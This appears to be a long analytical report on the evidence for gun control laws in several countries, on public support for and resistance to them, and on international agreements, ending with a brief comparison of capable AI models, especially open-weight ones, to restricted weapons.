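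Dantinne and André found that their strictness scores, which hardly predicted gun ownership, didn't predict gun homicide either. The correlation across 52 countries was 0.004. Gun homicide's correlation with gun availability was −0.26, too weak to rule out chance. Social conditions predicted gun homicide much better, with correlations of 0.68 for income inequality and 0.59 for infant mortality, which the study used to measure poverty. In a model combining the best predictors, only infant mortality remained significant.

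Poverty and inequality probably matter more than gun laws for differences this large. But 38 of the 52 countries had less than one gun homicide per 100,000 people a year, while Venezuela, Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago, Brazil and South Africa had more than 15, so a few very violent countries largely determine the correlations. The measure of gun availability is also poor for these countries. Dantinne and André used the share of suicides that involve a gun, which gives Jamaica a score of zero, even though it had 28 gun homicides per 100,000 people.

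Krüsselmann and colleagues list other measures, such as surveys of crime victims, accidental gun deaths and the Small Arms Survey's estimates, but note that researchers have questioned many of these too. Measurement errors unrelated to violence tend to hide a real relationship, so a weak result may just reflect bad data.

Violence can also affect gun laws and gun ownership. Venezuela had the second-strictest score in the sample and the highest gun homicide rate, at 39 per 100,000 people. A government facing that much violence has good reason to tighten the law, which would make strict laws appear to increase violence. In one of Dantinne and André's models, stricter law did go with more gun homicide. People may also buy guns because they fear crime, which would make gun ownership look more dangerous than it is. Altheimer and Boswell tried to account for this, so their mixed results deserve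 to be taken seriously.

Including the United States can also change the answer. *Greater US Gun Ownership, Lethality and Murder Rates* (2019) compares it with 22 other developed countries and splits the rate of gun murder into two parts:

gun murders per person = guns per person × gun murders per gun

Americans had 5.4 times as many guns per person as people elsewhere and about 5 times as many gun murders per gun, so their rate of gun murder was 27 times as high. If the number of guns per person fell to the level elsewhere but each gun remained as likely to be used in a murder, the rate would still be about five times as high. This assumes that murders fall in proportion to guns, which is unlikely if the most dangerous owners are the last to give theirs up.

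### The dispute over Australia

Australia's 1996 reforms are the best-known test of whether a gun ban and buyback save lives. Gun homicides and gun suicides were already falling before the reforms and kept falling afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether the reforms sped up the decline.

Leigh and Neill (2010) made the strongest case that Australia's gun reforms reduced deaths. They compared states by how many guns each had collected, and estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80 per cent, with no significant change in deaths by other means. The estimate for gun homicide was similar in size but much less certain. Comparing states is a good way to separate the buyback's effect from national trends. But Australia has only eight states and territories, and 80 per cent seems high for a programme that removed roughly a fifth of the country's guns. The new licensing rules may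 have caused some of the fall.

By contrast, Lee and Suardi (2010) looked for a sudden break in the long-run figures and found no large effect on gun homicide or gun suicide. Their test is poorly suited to detecting a gradual effect, however. *The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (2018), by Gilmour and colleagues, compares gun deaths with other deaths. It finds no extra fall in women's gun suicides, and a less favourable trend in men's than before. Suicides by other means were falling by 4.4 per cent a year, which a gun law can't explain. Something else was probably reducing suicide, and may have reduced gun suicide too.

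Gun laws also changed before 1996. *Mass shootings and firearm control* (2020) describes how some states, mainly Victoria, extended registration to rifles and shotguns and restricted military-style guns after mass shootings in Melbourne and Sydney. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that Gilmour and colleagues thought changes made in 1991 had probably prevented more deaths than the 1996 agreement. If they are right, the 1996 reforms achieved less than their supporters say, but gun laws as a whole may have achieved more.

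Mass shootings appear to have fallen much more sharply. Australia had 14 in the 15 years before the reforms, with 117 deaths, and no public mass shooting in the following 20 years. At the earlier rate there would have been about 19. Chance probably doesn't explain so large a difference, although mass shootings may come in clusters because attackers imitate one another. McPhedran and Baker (2011) objected that New Zealand had also gone without a mass shooting since 1997, even though the guns Australia had banned were still legal there. The 2019 Christchurch attack greatly weakened that objection. The 2025 Bondi attack showed the limits of Australia's ban, since one of the accused men legally owned six guns.

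*The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, a research review by Ramchand and Saunders, found the best evidence for a fall in gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women. That seems a fair reading. The evidence for a fall in overall homicide is weaker.

### Britain after the handgun ban

Handgun crime in England and Wales rose after the 1997 ban. A 2001 report from King's College London, commissioned by a campaign for shooting sports, counted 2,648 recorded offences with handguns in 1997–98 and 3,685 two years later, an increase of 39 per cent. Recorded crime with all guns except air weapons peaked at about 11,000 offences in 2005–06 and had more than halved by 2013–14.

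Neither the rise nor the fall is good evidence about the ban, though opponents tend to cite the rise and supporters the fall. The ban took handguns from licensed target shooters, and criminals mostly had other sources. Police also changed how they recorded crime in 1998 and 2002, which probably exaggerated the rise. Northern Ireland kept handguns legal, but the end of its armed conflict makes it a poor comparison.

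The ban's more direct aim was to prevent another massacre with a legally owned handgun, and there has not been one since. But other legally owned guns were good enough substitutes for two men who wanted to kill several people. One killed 12 people in Cumbria with a rifle and shotgun in 2010, and the other killed five in Plymouth with a shotgun in 2021.

### Which American laws have the best evidence?

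American states change their gun laws often, which gives researchers many more comparisons than Australia or Britain can. RAND, an American research organisation, has reviewed studies of these laws since 2016. In January, RAND (2026) said that the fifth and final planned edition covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. The review rates the evidence for each pairing of 18 kinds of law with eight kinds of outcome, 144 in all (RAND, *A Decade of Impact*, 2026).

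The ratings are inconclusive, limited, moderate and supportive. In the 2020 edition, the top rating required at least three high-quality studies that pointed the same way, according to The Trace (2020). Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, lists the latest results, including these:

| Kind of law | What it appears to reduce | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safe storage where children could reach a gun | Gun suicides, gun homicides and accidental shootings among young people | Supportive |
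| Higher minimum age to buy a gun | Gun suicides among young people | Supportive |
| Waiting periods | Gun suicides and all homicides | Moderate |
| Background checks by licensed dealers | Gun homicides | Moderate |
| No guns for people under domestic violence restraining orders | Killings of partners, with guns and overall | Moderate |
| Permit required to buy a gun | Gun homicides and all homicides | Limited |
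| Court orders to remove guns from people at high risk ("red flag" laws) | Gun suicides and all suicides | Limited |
| Bans on high-capacity magazines | Frequency or deadliness of mass shootings | Limited |

Some evidence that looser laws do harm also has the highest rating. Laws that let people use deadly force in public without first trying to retreat appear to increase homicide, as do laws that require officials to give a permit to carry a concealed gun to anyone who meets basic criteria.

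None of the laws with a moderate or supportive rating bans a type of gun. They mostly delay access, keep guns locked away or exclude people at higher risk. But mass shootings are rare enough that the effect of even a useful ban could be hard to detect, and RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) warned that policies with weak evidence might still be quite effective.

The ratings measure confidence that a law has an effect, not the size of the effect. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates that safe-storage laws cut all gun deaths by 6 per cent from their fifth year, with a plausible range of zero to 11 per cent. Six per cent of the roughly 40,000 American gun deaths each year is about 2,400, but many states already have such a law, so extending it to the rest would prevent fewer. The paper also estimates cuts of 5 per cent each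 for waiting periods and higher minimum ages, with more uncertainty.

The same study's best estimate, however, is that background checks are associated with 7 per cent more gun homicides, though the plausible range runs from 7 per cent fewer to 23 per cent more. RAND's moderate rating is probably a better guide because it draws on a wider set of studies, but this result is a reason to treat the rating with some caution.

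Reviewers also disagree about laws that require a permit to buy a gun. RAND has more confidence in these laws than before but still rates the evidence as limited. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of studies that compare each state with a weighted mix of similar states, finds compelling evidence that permit laws prevent gun deaths. It finds mixed results for most other laws and suggests that the same law may work better in some places.

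Enforcement could explain some of that variation. RAND's *The Effects of Surrender of Firearms by Prohibited Possessors* notes that federal law has no procedure for removing guns from people who lose the right to own them. In 2015, at least 19,000 Californians who had lost that right had previously bought a gun legally. RAND finds moderate evidence that laws requiring such people to surrender their guns reduce gun killings of partners. Only one of seven studies tested whether requiring surrender has an effect beyond that of banning possession. It found that pregnancy-associated homicides fell significantly more where the law required surrender.

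### Impulse and planning

Many of the better-supported laws limit access during a crisis that may pass. Their effect depends on how many people switch to something else and how deadly it is:

share of deaths prevented = 1 − s × (k₂ ÷ k₁)

Here s is the share of attackers who switch to a substitute, k₁ is the chance that an attack with the restricted weapon kills, and k₂ is the chance that an attack with the substitute kills. Suppose a gun attack kills one victim in five, an attack with the substitute kills one in twenty, and 90 per cent of attackers switch. The law would still prevent 77.5 per cent of the deaths. But it would prevent none of the deaths caused by someone who plans carefully and finds a substitute that is just as deadly.

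The link with gun ownership is clearer for killings at home, which are often impulsive. In a comparison of 33 European countries that Krüsselmann and colleagues reviewed, countries with more guns had more women killed by guns, but there was no significant link between guns and homicide overall. Leiden University (2024) reported that Krüsselmann later found a similar pattern. She pointed to countries such as Finland and Switzerland, where many people keep a gun at home and so have one within reach during a conflict between partners.

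Stamatel, Ratajczak and Hoekstra (2020), in *Do Gun Policies Really Protect Women?*, also found more gun killings of women where more civilians owned guns. Checking buyers for a history of domestic violence had no direct effect on killings of women across their whole sample, but in countries with many guns, these killings were moderately less common where buyers were checked. That makes sense because a check can only prevent a killing if the man would otherwise have had a gun.

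Norway is an unusual test because it removed particular guns from homes but left most others. In 2003 it stopped members of its National Guard from keeping their military weapons at home. *Mixed Impact of Firearms Restrictions on Fatal Firearm Injuries in Males* (Gjertsen, Leenaars and Vollrath, 2013) reports that gun homicides of men then fell by 64 per cent. Other homicides showed no significant change, so there was no sign that killers switched to other methods. But only 8 per cent of the 5,660 gun deaths counted over four decades were homicides, or about 11 a year, so a few cases could change the percentage a lot. Three earlier Norwegian restrictions had no significant effect on gun homicide.

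American homicide figures also suggest that people don't simply swap guns for other weapons. *Firearm Homicide Surges From 1979 to 2023* (2026) examines two periods when killings rose sharply, 1985–1993 and 2014–2021. In the second, there were about 31,500 more gun deaths than there would have been at the earlier rate, while homicides without guns fell in both periods. The second surge was worse in states where the value of stolen guns per person had been high beforehand (r = 0.68). The number of guns alone can't explain why killings rose when they did, but it may have made the social disruption of those years deadlier.

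The evidence on suicide is harder to interpret. RAND reports that household gun ownership accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in suicide rates between American states, more than any other factor it examined. But *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada* (Langmann, 2020) found that new screening and licensing laws did not reduce men's overall suicide rate. After the laws of 1991 and 1994, fewer men aged 45 to 59 killed themselves with guns, but suicides by another method rose enough to leave the total almost unchanged. The same happened among older men. RAND's best evidence on suicide concerns young people, who may act more impulsively, so the Canadian result doesn't contradict it.

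A restriction can therefore reduce harm even when most of the weapons remain in private hands, if it keeps them away from people in the hours or days when those people are most dangerous. Norway still has about as many guns per person as Switzerland. Planned attacks are harder to prevent this way. The man who killed Shinzo Abe spent months making his gun, so a waiting period of a few weeks would have made little difference.

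## Why do citizens and governments support or resist weapons controls?

Small majorities in the United States and the EU favour stricter gun laws, and gun owners accept many of the rules that non-owners want. Owners and non-owners disagree most about bans on types of gun, because only owners have to give anything up. Governments tend to act soon after a massacre, when public support is highest. They often struggle to complete their reforms, because most voters lose interest while gun owners stay engaged.

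### Who owns guns, and why

Most American gun owners (72 per cent) call protection a major reason for owning a gun, far more than cite hunting or sport, according to Pew Research Center's *For Most U.S. Gun Owners, Protection Is the Main Reason* (2023). Nearly a third of American adults own a gun, and about four in five of them feel safer with it. Fewer of the people who live with someone else's gun feel safer (57 per cent), and more of them worry about having it in the home (27 per cent, compared with 12 per cent of owners).

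Europeans have fewer guns and give different reasons for owning them. The European Commission's *Firearms in the European Union* (2020) describes a September 2013 survey of 26,555 people, in which 5 per cent owned a gun and another 5 per cent used to. Among current and former owners, 35 per cent mentioned hunting, 29 per cent work such as police or army service, 23 per cent sport and 14 per cent protection. Protection was the most common reason in the Czech Republic, Lithuania and Belgium, but the national figures are rough because the survey included an average of only about 90 current or former owners per country.

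Canadian owners fall somewhere in between. Public Safety Canada's *Buyback Program Awareness Campaign* (2023) reports on eight focus groups and an online survey of 2,000 gun owners. The government commissioned the research to help advertise its buyback. Forty per cent of the owners surveyed gave target shooting as a main reason for owning guns, 34 per cent hunting for food, 33 per cent hunting for sport and 30 per cent protection.

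The Canadian sample may be unusual, because its members had volunteered to take online surveys. A third said they definitely or probably owned a newly banned gun. If that were true of all of Canada's more than two million licensed owners, around 700,000 people would own one, yet fewer than 38,000 had declared a banned gun by the 2026 deadline. Many respondents were probably confused about what the ban covered, since a third said it was unclear which guns were eligible for the buyback. The study is therefore better evidence of owners' reasons than of how common each reason is.

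### Who wants stricter laws

*Majorities Favor Stricter Gun Laws, Assault Rifle Ban* (Brenan, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of Americans in the latest Gallup poll wanted stricter laws on gun sales and 54 per cent wanted to ban assault rifles. Stanford Public Pulse's *Overall Policy Direction*, which combines 18 national surveys from 2022 to 2025, finds similar support for stricter laws, usually between 50 and 60 per cent. Only about 8 to 16 per cent of Americans want looser laws.

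Gun owners and non-owners disagree much more about some rules than others. The table shows the share of each group that favours each rule, from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of specific gun policy proposals* (2023).

| Proposal | Gun owners | Non-owners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop people with mental illness from buying guns | 87% | 89% | 2 points |
| Raise the minimum age for buying a gun to 21 | 68% | 86% | 18 points |
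| Ban magazines that hold more than 10 rounds | 45% | 78% | 33 points |
| Ban assault-style weapons | 43% | 77% | 34 points |
| Let people carry concealed guns in more places | 68% | 31% | 37 points |

Gun owners mostly accept rules that keep guns from other people, such as the young or the mentally ill, but they are much less willing to accept limits on what they themselves can own. Even so, more than four in ten American gun owners would ban assault-style weapons.

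Americans also support stricter gun laws more than they support reducing the number of guns. Stanford Public Pulse cites a poll in which 55 per cent opposed stricter laws when the question described them as limiting the total number of guns. In *Gun Policy*, Newport, Neman and Fufunan (2026) find that Americans favour both stricter laws and a constitutional right to own a gun, and oppose a ban on handguns. An American politician who proposed Australia's current policy, which is meant to reduce the number of guns, would probably find less support than polls about stricter laws in general suggest.

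Gun owners and non-owners disagree less in Europe. In the EU survey, 53 per cent of respondents thought stricter rules on who may own, buy or sell guns were the best way to reduce gun crime, while 39 per cent preferred another approach. Among current and former owners, 42 per cent chose stricter rules, compared with 54 per cent of everyone else.

Fear of gun crime poorly predicts support for stricter laws. In Italy, 76 per cent of people thought their country had a lot of gun crime, the highest share in the EU, but only 45 per cent chose stricter rules. In France, the figures were 66 and 36 per cent. People who fear crime may doubt that criminals will obey a new law, or may want a gun themselves.

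### Why people resist

People have more reason to want a gun for protection where they can't rely on the police. In a survey of EU countries, 23 per cent of current and former gun owners in the 13 countries that had joined since 2004 mentioned protection, compared with 11 per cent in the older member countries. Lower trust in the police could explain the difference, but the survey didn't measure trust. The herders in northern Kenya who keep guns to guard their livestock are a clearer example of people arming themselves where they can't rely on the police.

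Many owners probably overestimate how much safer a gun makes them, given the evidence on suicide and on killings of women at home. Gallup's *Majority in U.S. Continues to Favor Stricter Gun Laws* reports that Americans in general tend to think a gun makes a home safer, so this belief isn't limited to owners. But someone who lives an hour from the nearest police station can't count on police arriving quickly, and a stricter gun law doesn't change that.

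In the United States, party predicts opinion on gun laws better than gun ownership does. When Pew Research Center asked whether it was too easy to get a gun legally, non-owners were 35 percentage points more likely than owners to say yes, while Democrats were 52 points more likely than Republicans. If people only wanted to protect their own guns, ownership should matter more than party. Guns seem to have become a sign of political identity, including for many people who don't own one.

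Attachment to tradition doesn't explain much of the opposition to Canada's buyback. Three-quarters of the owners in the Canadian study said protecting traditional values and activities was important, but supporters of the buyback were slightly more likely to say so than opponents (77 against 72 per cent).

**Livelihood and sport.** Hunters, farmers and sport shooters use guns lawfully, and a ban can deprive them of food, income or a hobby. In the Canadian study, 9 per cent of owners hunted as part of an Indigenous tradition or treaty right. Opposition was strongest among people with many guns. Of those who owned five or more, 40 per cent supported the ban on assault-style guns, compared with 71 per cent of those who owned one.

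Some complaints of this kind overstate how strict the law is. In the Cowra Guardian's *Gun laws under fire*, a livestock agent in New South Wales objects to the state's new limits because his farming friends need "at least two to three guns" to control pests, but the limit for farmers is ten. He would have a better case against the reclassification of some types of gun that farmers may use, which was also part of the reforms.

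**Fear of later confiscation.** Some Canadian owners whose guns were still legal expected the government to ban those too. In focus groups, some found advertisements with the words "coming soon" ominous. The government did ban more guns in 2024 and 2025.

This fear makes registration harder to introduce, since a register does help a government collect guns, as it did in Britain. A government can promise never to use its register that way, but owners know the promise can't bind later governments.

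Most gun owners in the Canadian focus groups disliked the ban, and many thought it unfair to target people who had bought their guns legally. They called the buyback a waste of money because it did nothing about smuggling. Few saw people like themselves as a major part of the problem. Asked for the two main causes of gun violence, 69 per cent of survey respondents named gangs and organised crime.

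The government had trouble talking to these owners without offending them. Public Safety Canada's *Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program Public Awareness Campaign 2025* (2025) describes 11 more focus groups, in which researchers read out a draft radio advertisement about community safety. Many non-owners said it made them feel relieved or hopeful, but many owners felt accused and thought the government was talking to everyone except them. People especially disliked a picture of a farm, because they felt it blamed rural hunters for violence that mostly happens elsewhere.

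The owners have a point, since the man whose attack in Nova Scotia led to the 2020 ban had no gun licence and had smuggled most of his guns from the United States. But the man who killed six people at a Quebec City mosque in 2017 owned his guns legally, as did one of the men accused of the Bondi attack. Thieves also take many guns from lawful owners. Nearly all owners are harmless, but a rule that applies only to known criminals would not cover people who later commit their first crime.

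People who resent a weapons control may still comply with it. Among people in the Canadian survey who might have owned a banned gun, 48 per cent said they would take part in the buyback willingly, down from 73 per cent a year earlier. Another 34 per cent would take part only because they had to, and 12 per cent would refuse. The 107 people who said they would refuse gave various reasons, and only 5 per cent of them mentioned protection. Owners eventually declared about 41 per cent of the estimated number of banned guns, so the survey was a poor predictor of what they did.

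### Why people support controls

Mass shootings temporarily increase support for stricter gun laws. In October 2021, 52 per cent of Americans wanted stricter laws. After shootings in Buffalo, New York, and at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the share rose to 66 per cent in June 2022, then fell to 57 per cent by that October, according to Gallup's *Diminished Majority Supports Stricter Gun Laws In U.S.*

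Domestic violence affects opinion less suddenly. Newport and colleagues find that most Americans want to keep guns from people convicted of domestic violence or under a restraining order for it. In the EU survey, women were more likely than men to favour stricter rules (58 against 48 per cent). Women may have more to fear from a gun at home, and they are much less likely to own one, but the survey can't show which of these explains more of the difference.

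Suicide accounts for most gun deaths in Canada and the United States, but only 28 per cent of the Canadian gun owners named suicide or mental health among the two main causes of gun violence. Some may not have thought of suicide as violence. Laws that delay or limit access to guns during a crisis are among those best supported by evidence, so campaigners for stricter laws may be neglecting one of their stronger arguments.

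Trust in government also seems to matter. In the Canadian study, 44 per cent of the buyback's supporters felt they had a real say in what politicians do, compared with 30 per cent of its opponents. Opponents were also more likely to think that government is usually wasteful (68 per cent, compared with 57 per cent of supporters). The causation could run in either direction, since an owner who has just lost a rifle to a ban may well think less of the government.

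Many people support controls without expecting much from them. WFIR News' *Roanoke College Poll* (2026) reports that 57 per cent of Virginians wanted to ban semi-automatic rifles and 71 per cent wanted to license gun owners, but only 49 per cent thought stricter laws would make them safer. This can be rational, because a ban hardly affects people who don't own guns, so even a small chance that it saves lives is reason enough for them to support it.

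### Three referendums

Brazil and Switzerland have put gun laws to a national vote. Referendums are a harder test of public support than polls because both sides campaign and the result has consequences.

| | Proposal | In favour | Against | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, October 2005 | Ban the sale of guns and ammunition to civilians | 36% | 64% | 78% |
| Switzerland, February 2011 | Keep army guns in arsenals, require proof of need and set up a national register | 44% | 56% | 49% |
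| Switzerland, May 2019 | Adopt the EU's stricter gun rules | 64% | 36% | 44% |

In Brazil, early polls showed a large majority for the ban. Its supporters, including the government and the Catholic Church, argued that guns at home turned quarrels into killings and that many criminals' guns had once been legal. Opponents, funded mostly by two Brazilian gun and ammunition manufacturers, argued that the police couldn't protect people and that criminals would stay armed. They also told voters that the ban would take away a right, which appealed even to people who didn't want to own a gun.

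Brazilian voters rejected the ban in every state. A corruption scandal had damaged the government that year, so some people may have voted against the government more than against the ban. The vote left in place the strict licensing rules that Congress had passed in 2003, so guns remained legal but hard to buy. American opinion is similar, in that majorities favor stricter laws but oppose a handgun ban.

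Swiss men who serve in the army usually keep their rifle at home. Most cantons rejected the 2011 proposal, whose supporters said that keeping rifles at home led to suicides and made domestic violence deadlier. Opponents said the proposal would insult citizens whom the state trusted to defend the country, and that suicidal people would find another way to kill themselves. They could also point out that the army had already stopped most soldiers from keeping ammunition at home and let them store their rifles in an arsenal.

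Eight years later the Swiss approved new restrictions by a wide margin, with only one canton, Ticino, voting no. The EU had tightened its rules after the 2015 attacks in Paris. If Switzerland didn't follow, it risked losing its place in the Schengen area, which lets people cross borders without passport checks. Shooting groups called the rules a foreign order to disarm. The government had won an exception that let soldiers keep their rifles after leaving the army, and it talked mostly about travel, trade and police cooperation.

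The second Swiss proposal required less of gun owners than the first, and rejecting it could have had serious consequences for everyone else. This gave voters who had never thought much about guns a reason to vote yes, so the 20-point swing between the two votes doesn't mean that the Swiss had turned against guns.

### A right or a privilege

Parker's comparison of 28 countries found that only the United States and Yemen treat gun ownership as a basic right. The rest treat it as a privilege, which means applicants must meet the state's conditions, and in most countries these include a good reason for wanting a gun. Where ownership is a right, people can have a gun unless the state has a reason to refuse, such as a serious criminal conviction.

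The Small Arms Survey notes that countries which recognise a right to own guns tend to have looser laws. But a country can recognise the right and still restrict guns tightly. Mexico, which was not in Parker's sample, has a constitutional right to keep a gun at home, yet it has only two legal gun shops. Its constitution lets Congress decide which guns people may have, and Congress has used that power extensively.

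The US Constitution only partly explains America's loose gun laws. They were loose by international standards long before 2008, when the Supreme Court struck down Washington, DC's handgun ban and ruled for the first time that the Second Amendment protects an individual's right to own a gun. The ruling did make it much harder for cities and states to adopt stricter laws.

The Court may soon go further. Eleven states and the District of Columbia ban semi-automatic rifles, and in the first week of December 2026 the Court heard a challenge to such bans (Burton and Radcliffe, 2026, *Why the assault weapons debate isn't going anywhere*). The justices seemed divided, but many observers expect them to rule against the bans in 2027. If they do, a policy that 54 per cent of Americans support would become unconstitutional.

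Gun owners who dislike a law don't always claim a right to own guns. In the Canadian study, 68 per cent of respondents agreed that owning a gun is a privilege and not a right, including about half of those who opposed the buyback. Most of the opponents' objections were about fairness and waste, which a government can at least try to address.

### Why governments act

Shocking attacks are the most common trigger for new weapons controls. Parker found that mass shootings had led to new gun laws in at least seven of the 28 countries over about 20 years. Rising crime has the same effect, but less often. Attacks have the most influence where gun violence is rare, probably because people there see a massacre as a failure of the law rather than part of ordinary life.

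Laws passed after an attack often address its details. According to Outlook India's *Australian PM Albanese Announces November Start For Major Gun Buyback Scheme* (2026), the Bondi attackers used a straight-pull rifle, which can fire faster than an ordinary bolt-action rifle. New South Wales has since moved straight-pull rifles into a more restricted category. The change makes political sense, but the next attacker may use a different weapon.

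Gun laws also place very little burden on most voters. About one in 33 people in New South Wales has a gun licence, and about 18 per cent of them can take part in the buyback, or roughly one person in 180. Everyone else pays only through their taxes.

Governments also have their own interest in weapons controls, because a state that can't control who is armed will struggle to collect taxes, enforce court rulings or put down a rebellion. British ministers supported the Firearms Act of 1920 partly because they feared a revolution, although in public they talked more about crime. Even Yemen, where citizens have a right to own guns, has tried to limit them. The Small Arms Survey (2007) found that the authorities in Yemen and Ireland were turning to similar measures, such as encouraging people to give up their guns, despite vastly different levels of violence.

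The Government of Canada said it banned assault-style guns because they had been used in many of the country's mass shootings over 40 years and were too deadly for civilians. It said it still supported hunting and sport shooting. The government was trying to show that the ban was aimed at a small group of guns rather than at most owners, but the focus groups suggest that many owners weren't convinced.

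### Why governments delay or refuse

A minority can defeat a weapons law that most voters favour if enough of its members vote on that issue alone. Suppose 60 per cent of voters favour a stricter law and 40 per cent oppose it. If 2 per cent of the supporters and 10 per cent of the opponents will choose a party on this issue alone, the party that backs the law gains 1.2 per cent of the electorate and loses 4 per cent. NRA-ILA (2020), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, has an obvious interest in making a version of this argument, but it cited Gallup figures showing that very few Americans considered gun control the country's most pressing issue.

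In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, the US Senate voted on a bill to require background checks for more gun sales. In polls, around nine in ten Americans favoured the checks, but the bill won only 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

Owners' groups can also delay a law after it has passed. The Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights and other groups challenged the 2020 ban in court. They lost in 2023, when a judge ruled the government had acted within its powers, but the Western Standard reports that their Supreme Court case has delayed enforcement until at least 2027.

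European gun owners have lobbied too, often for a different kind of control. An Italian campaigner named Favaro told Euronews (2023) that he wanted "common sense gun laws" and praised the Czech system, which checks applicants carefully but lets those who pass carry a gun in public. He complained that most laws focus on the weapon's technical details. American evidence partly supports him, since the best-supported laws mostly govern people and storage. But that doesn't mean more people should carry guns, and looser rules on carrying appear to increase homicide.

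Cost is another obstacle. Canada's compensation programme has a budget of $742 million, and Australia's will cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A government has to pay this money up front, while any lives saved are spread over many years and the people saved can't be identified.

In federal countries, the government that passes a gun law often needs another government to enforce it. Alberta and Saskatchewan obstructed Canada's federal gun buyback. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1997 that Congress couldn't order local police to carry out federal background checks. Federal systems also let states pass stricter laws of their own, as New York and California have done, though people can easily bring in guns from states with looser laws.

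The gun industry probably has the most influence where it employs many people or pays for campaigns, as in Brazil in 2005. Batista Cabanas (2026) reports in *Should the EU grow its gun industry, or regulate it more?* that Europeans generally see gun ownership as a privilege, but Italy, Germany and Austria are among the world's leading gun exporters, and EU leaders want factories to produce more weapons because the world has become less stable. A government can restrict guns at home while promoting their sale abroad, and it may face little opposition to either.

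### Australia after Bondi

Australia's response to the Bondi attack shows most of these pressures. Within days, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a national buyback and pointed out that the country had more guns than at the time of the Port Arthur massacre. According to the Forbes Advocate, New South Wales has capped the number of guns per owner at four or ten, cut licence terms from five years to two, required storage checks before anyone buys another gun and removed most appeals to a tribunal.

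State officials have tried hard not to blame gun owners. Police Commissioner Mal Lanyon said the buyback was "simply about limiting the number of firearms that are in the community" (Crosby, 2026, *Gun buyback starts before rules are set*). The police minister, Yasmin Catley, argued that fewer guns would mean fewer that could fall into the wrong hands. This is an argument about theft, and it is reasonable, because a burglar who breaks into a house with 30 guns can arm many people. A royal commission set up after the attack also supported a buyback. In its interim report, the commission expected a buyback to reduce the number of guns available, according to the Grenfell Record's *Gun buyback program set for Grenfell in 2027*. That is a more modest claim than saying a buyback would prevent attacks.

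Only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory have signed up to the national scheme, while the other states and territories have run their own or ruled one out, Xinhua reports. Queensland, Tasmania and the Northern Territory, which all have conservative governments, declined to join. Queensland's premier, David Crisafulli, said that "good people should be able to have weapons" and that terrorists and crooks should have none, according to Orange City Life's *Buyback looms as premier backs 'good people' with guns*. Canadian owners made the same complaint. This argument leaves open how the police should tell the two groups apart, since one of the accused men at Bondi had passed every check.

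Cost may have contributed to these refusals. Orange City Life reports that the federal and state governments split the bill equally. In 1996, by contrast, the federal government paid for the buyback with a one-off tax, and every state took part. The conservative prime minister, John Howard, was also restricting guns against the wishes of many of his own voters, which made it harder for other conservatives to treat the issue as partisan.

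New South Wales began collecting guns on 2 November 2026 and took in just under 2,000 in the first month. This low total is weak evidence of whether owners are willing to hand in their guns, because only six police stations took part, each with up to four appointments a day, or about 500 in total for the month. Owners who got an appointment therefore brought in about four guns on average. Even including the guns that owners had applied to hand in later, the total was only 4 per cent of the 274,000 that the state says it could collect.

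The police would need to collect about 23,000 guns a month, nearly 12 times as many as in November, to reach 274,000 in the 12 months the scheme is open. Another 34 stations opened on 1 December. If all 40 offer four appointments a day and owners keep bringing four guns each, the police could collect about 13,000 a month. More stations will open in January and February, so the police could reach the full number, but only if owners fill nearly every appointment.

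Owners also have good reasons to wait. The first phase pays no more than A$1,000 a gun, but a second phase in 2027 will pay up to A$10,000 for more valuable ones. The state hasn't finished the rules on who can keep more than ten guns. Catley said that farmers with several properties, for example, might need more than ten, but Crosby notes that the draft rules don't let farmers apply on that ground.

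The best reason for owners to wait before handing in their guns is the state election in March 2027. The opposition Coalition has promised to abolish the limits for farmers and sport shooters, and the right-wing party One Nation would scrap the limits and the buyback, according to UA.News. Many rural stations won't take guns until mid-January or later, so owners there will have only a couple of months before the vote. A farmer with 15 guns who expects the Coalition to win has little reason to give up five of them now.

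### Why UN agreements leave civilian guns alone

No global agreement sets standards for civilian gun ownership, although the UN came fairly close to attempting one. In 1997 its Economic and Social Council encouraged countries to consider licences, records of guns, storage rules, amnesties and penalties for misuse. It also wanted to discuss a declaration of principles. The UN published a study of national gun laws and planned a database and a report every two years. According to Parker, these plans came to nothing, and the subject disappeared from the agenda of the UN's crime commission after 1998.

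In 2001 UN members negotiated the Programme of Action, a non-binding agreement on the illegal trade in small arms, and expressly removed civilian ownership from the talks. John Bolton, then a senior American official, had told the conference that the United States would not accept limits on civilian ownership. Because the negotiators worked by consensus, one determined country could keep the subject out. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which covers international sales, goes further by acknowledging in its preamble that people lawfully own guns for sport and other purposes.

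American opposition is only part of the explanation. Most governments consider gun ownership a domestic matter, and their laws differ so much that they don't agree on what counts as a military weapon. Smuggling is easier to negotiate about because every government can oppose it without changing what its own citizens may own.

Regional agreements have gone much further. Parker counted eight since 1991 that deal with civilian ownership, covering more than 110 countries, and four of them are legally binding. A southern African protocol requires members to register all civilian guns, and one for East Africa bans civilians from owning semi-automatic rifles. The United States belongs to none of the eight. Neighbours have a stronger reason to cooperate, because a gun sold legally in one country can reach the next the same day. Kenya signed the East African protocol in 2004, but herders in its north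 still rely on illegal guns.

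## In what ways is a capable AI model like a restricted weapon?

A capable AI model is like a restricted weapon in that most people use it harmlessly but a few could do great harm with it. A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds. How easily a government can control a model depends on who holds copies of its weights. A hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers and which users reach over the internet, is easier to control than almost any gun. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, copy and run, is much harder to control.

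### Arguments from gun control

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, uses gun bans to argue for AI bans. He wants the US government to test powerful models, including open-weight ones, and ban any that fail. The reporter Tony Peng objects that published weights are "shared globally in minutes", so a ban would stop only law-abiding companies. MacCarthy replies that opponents of gun control make much the same argument, and that governments have banned guns anyway "to the great improvement of public safety".

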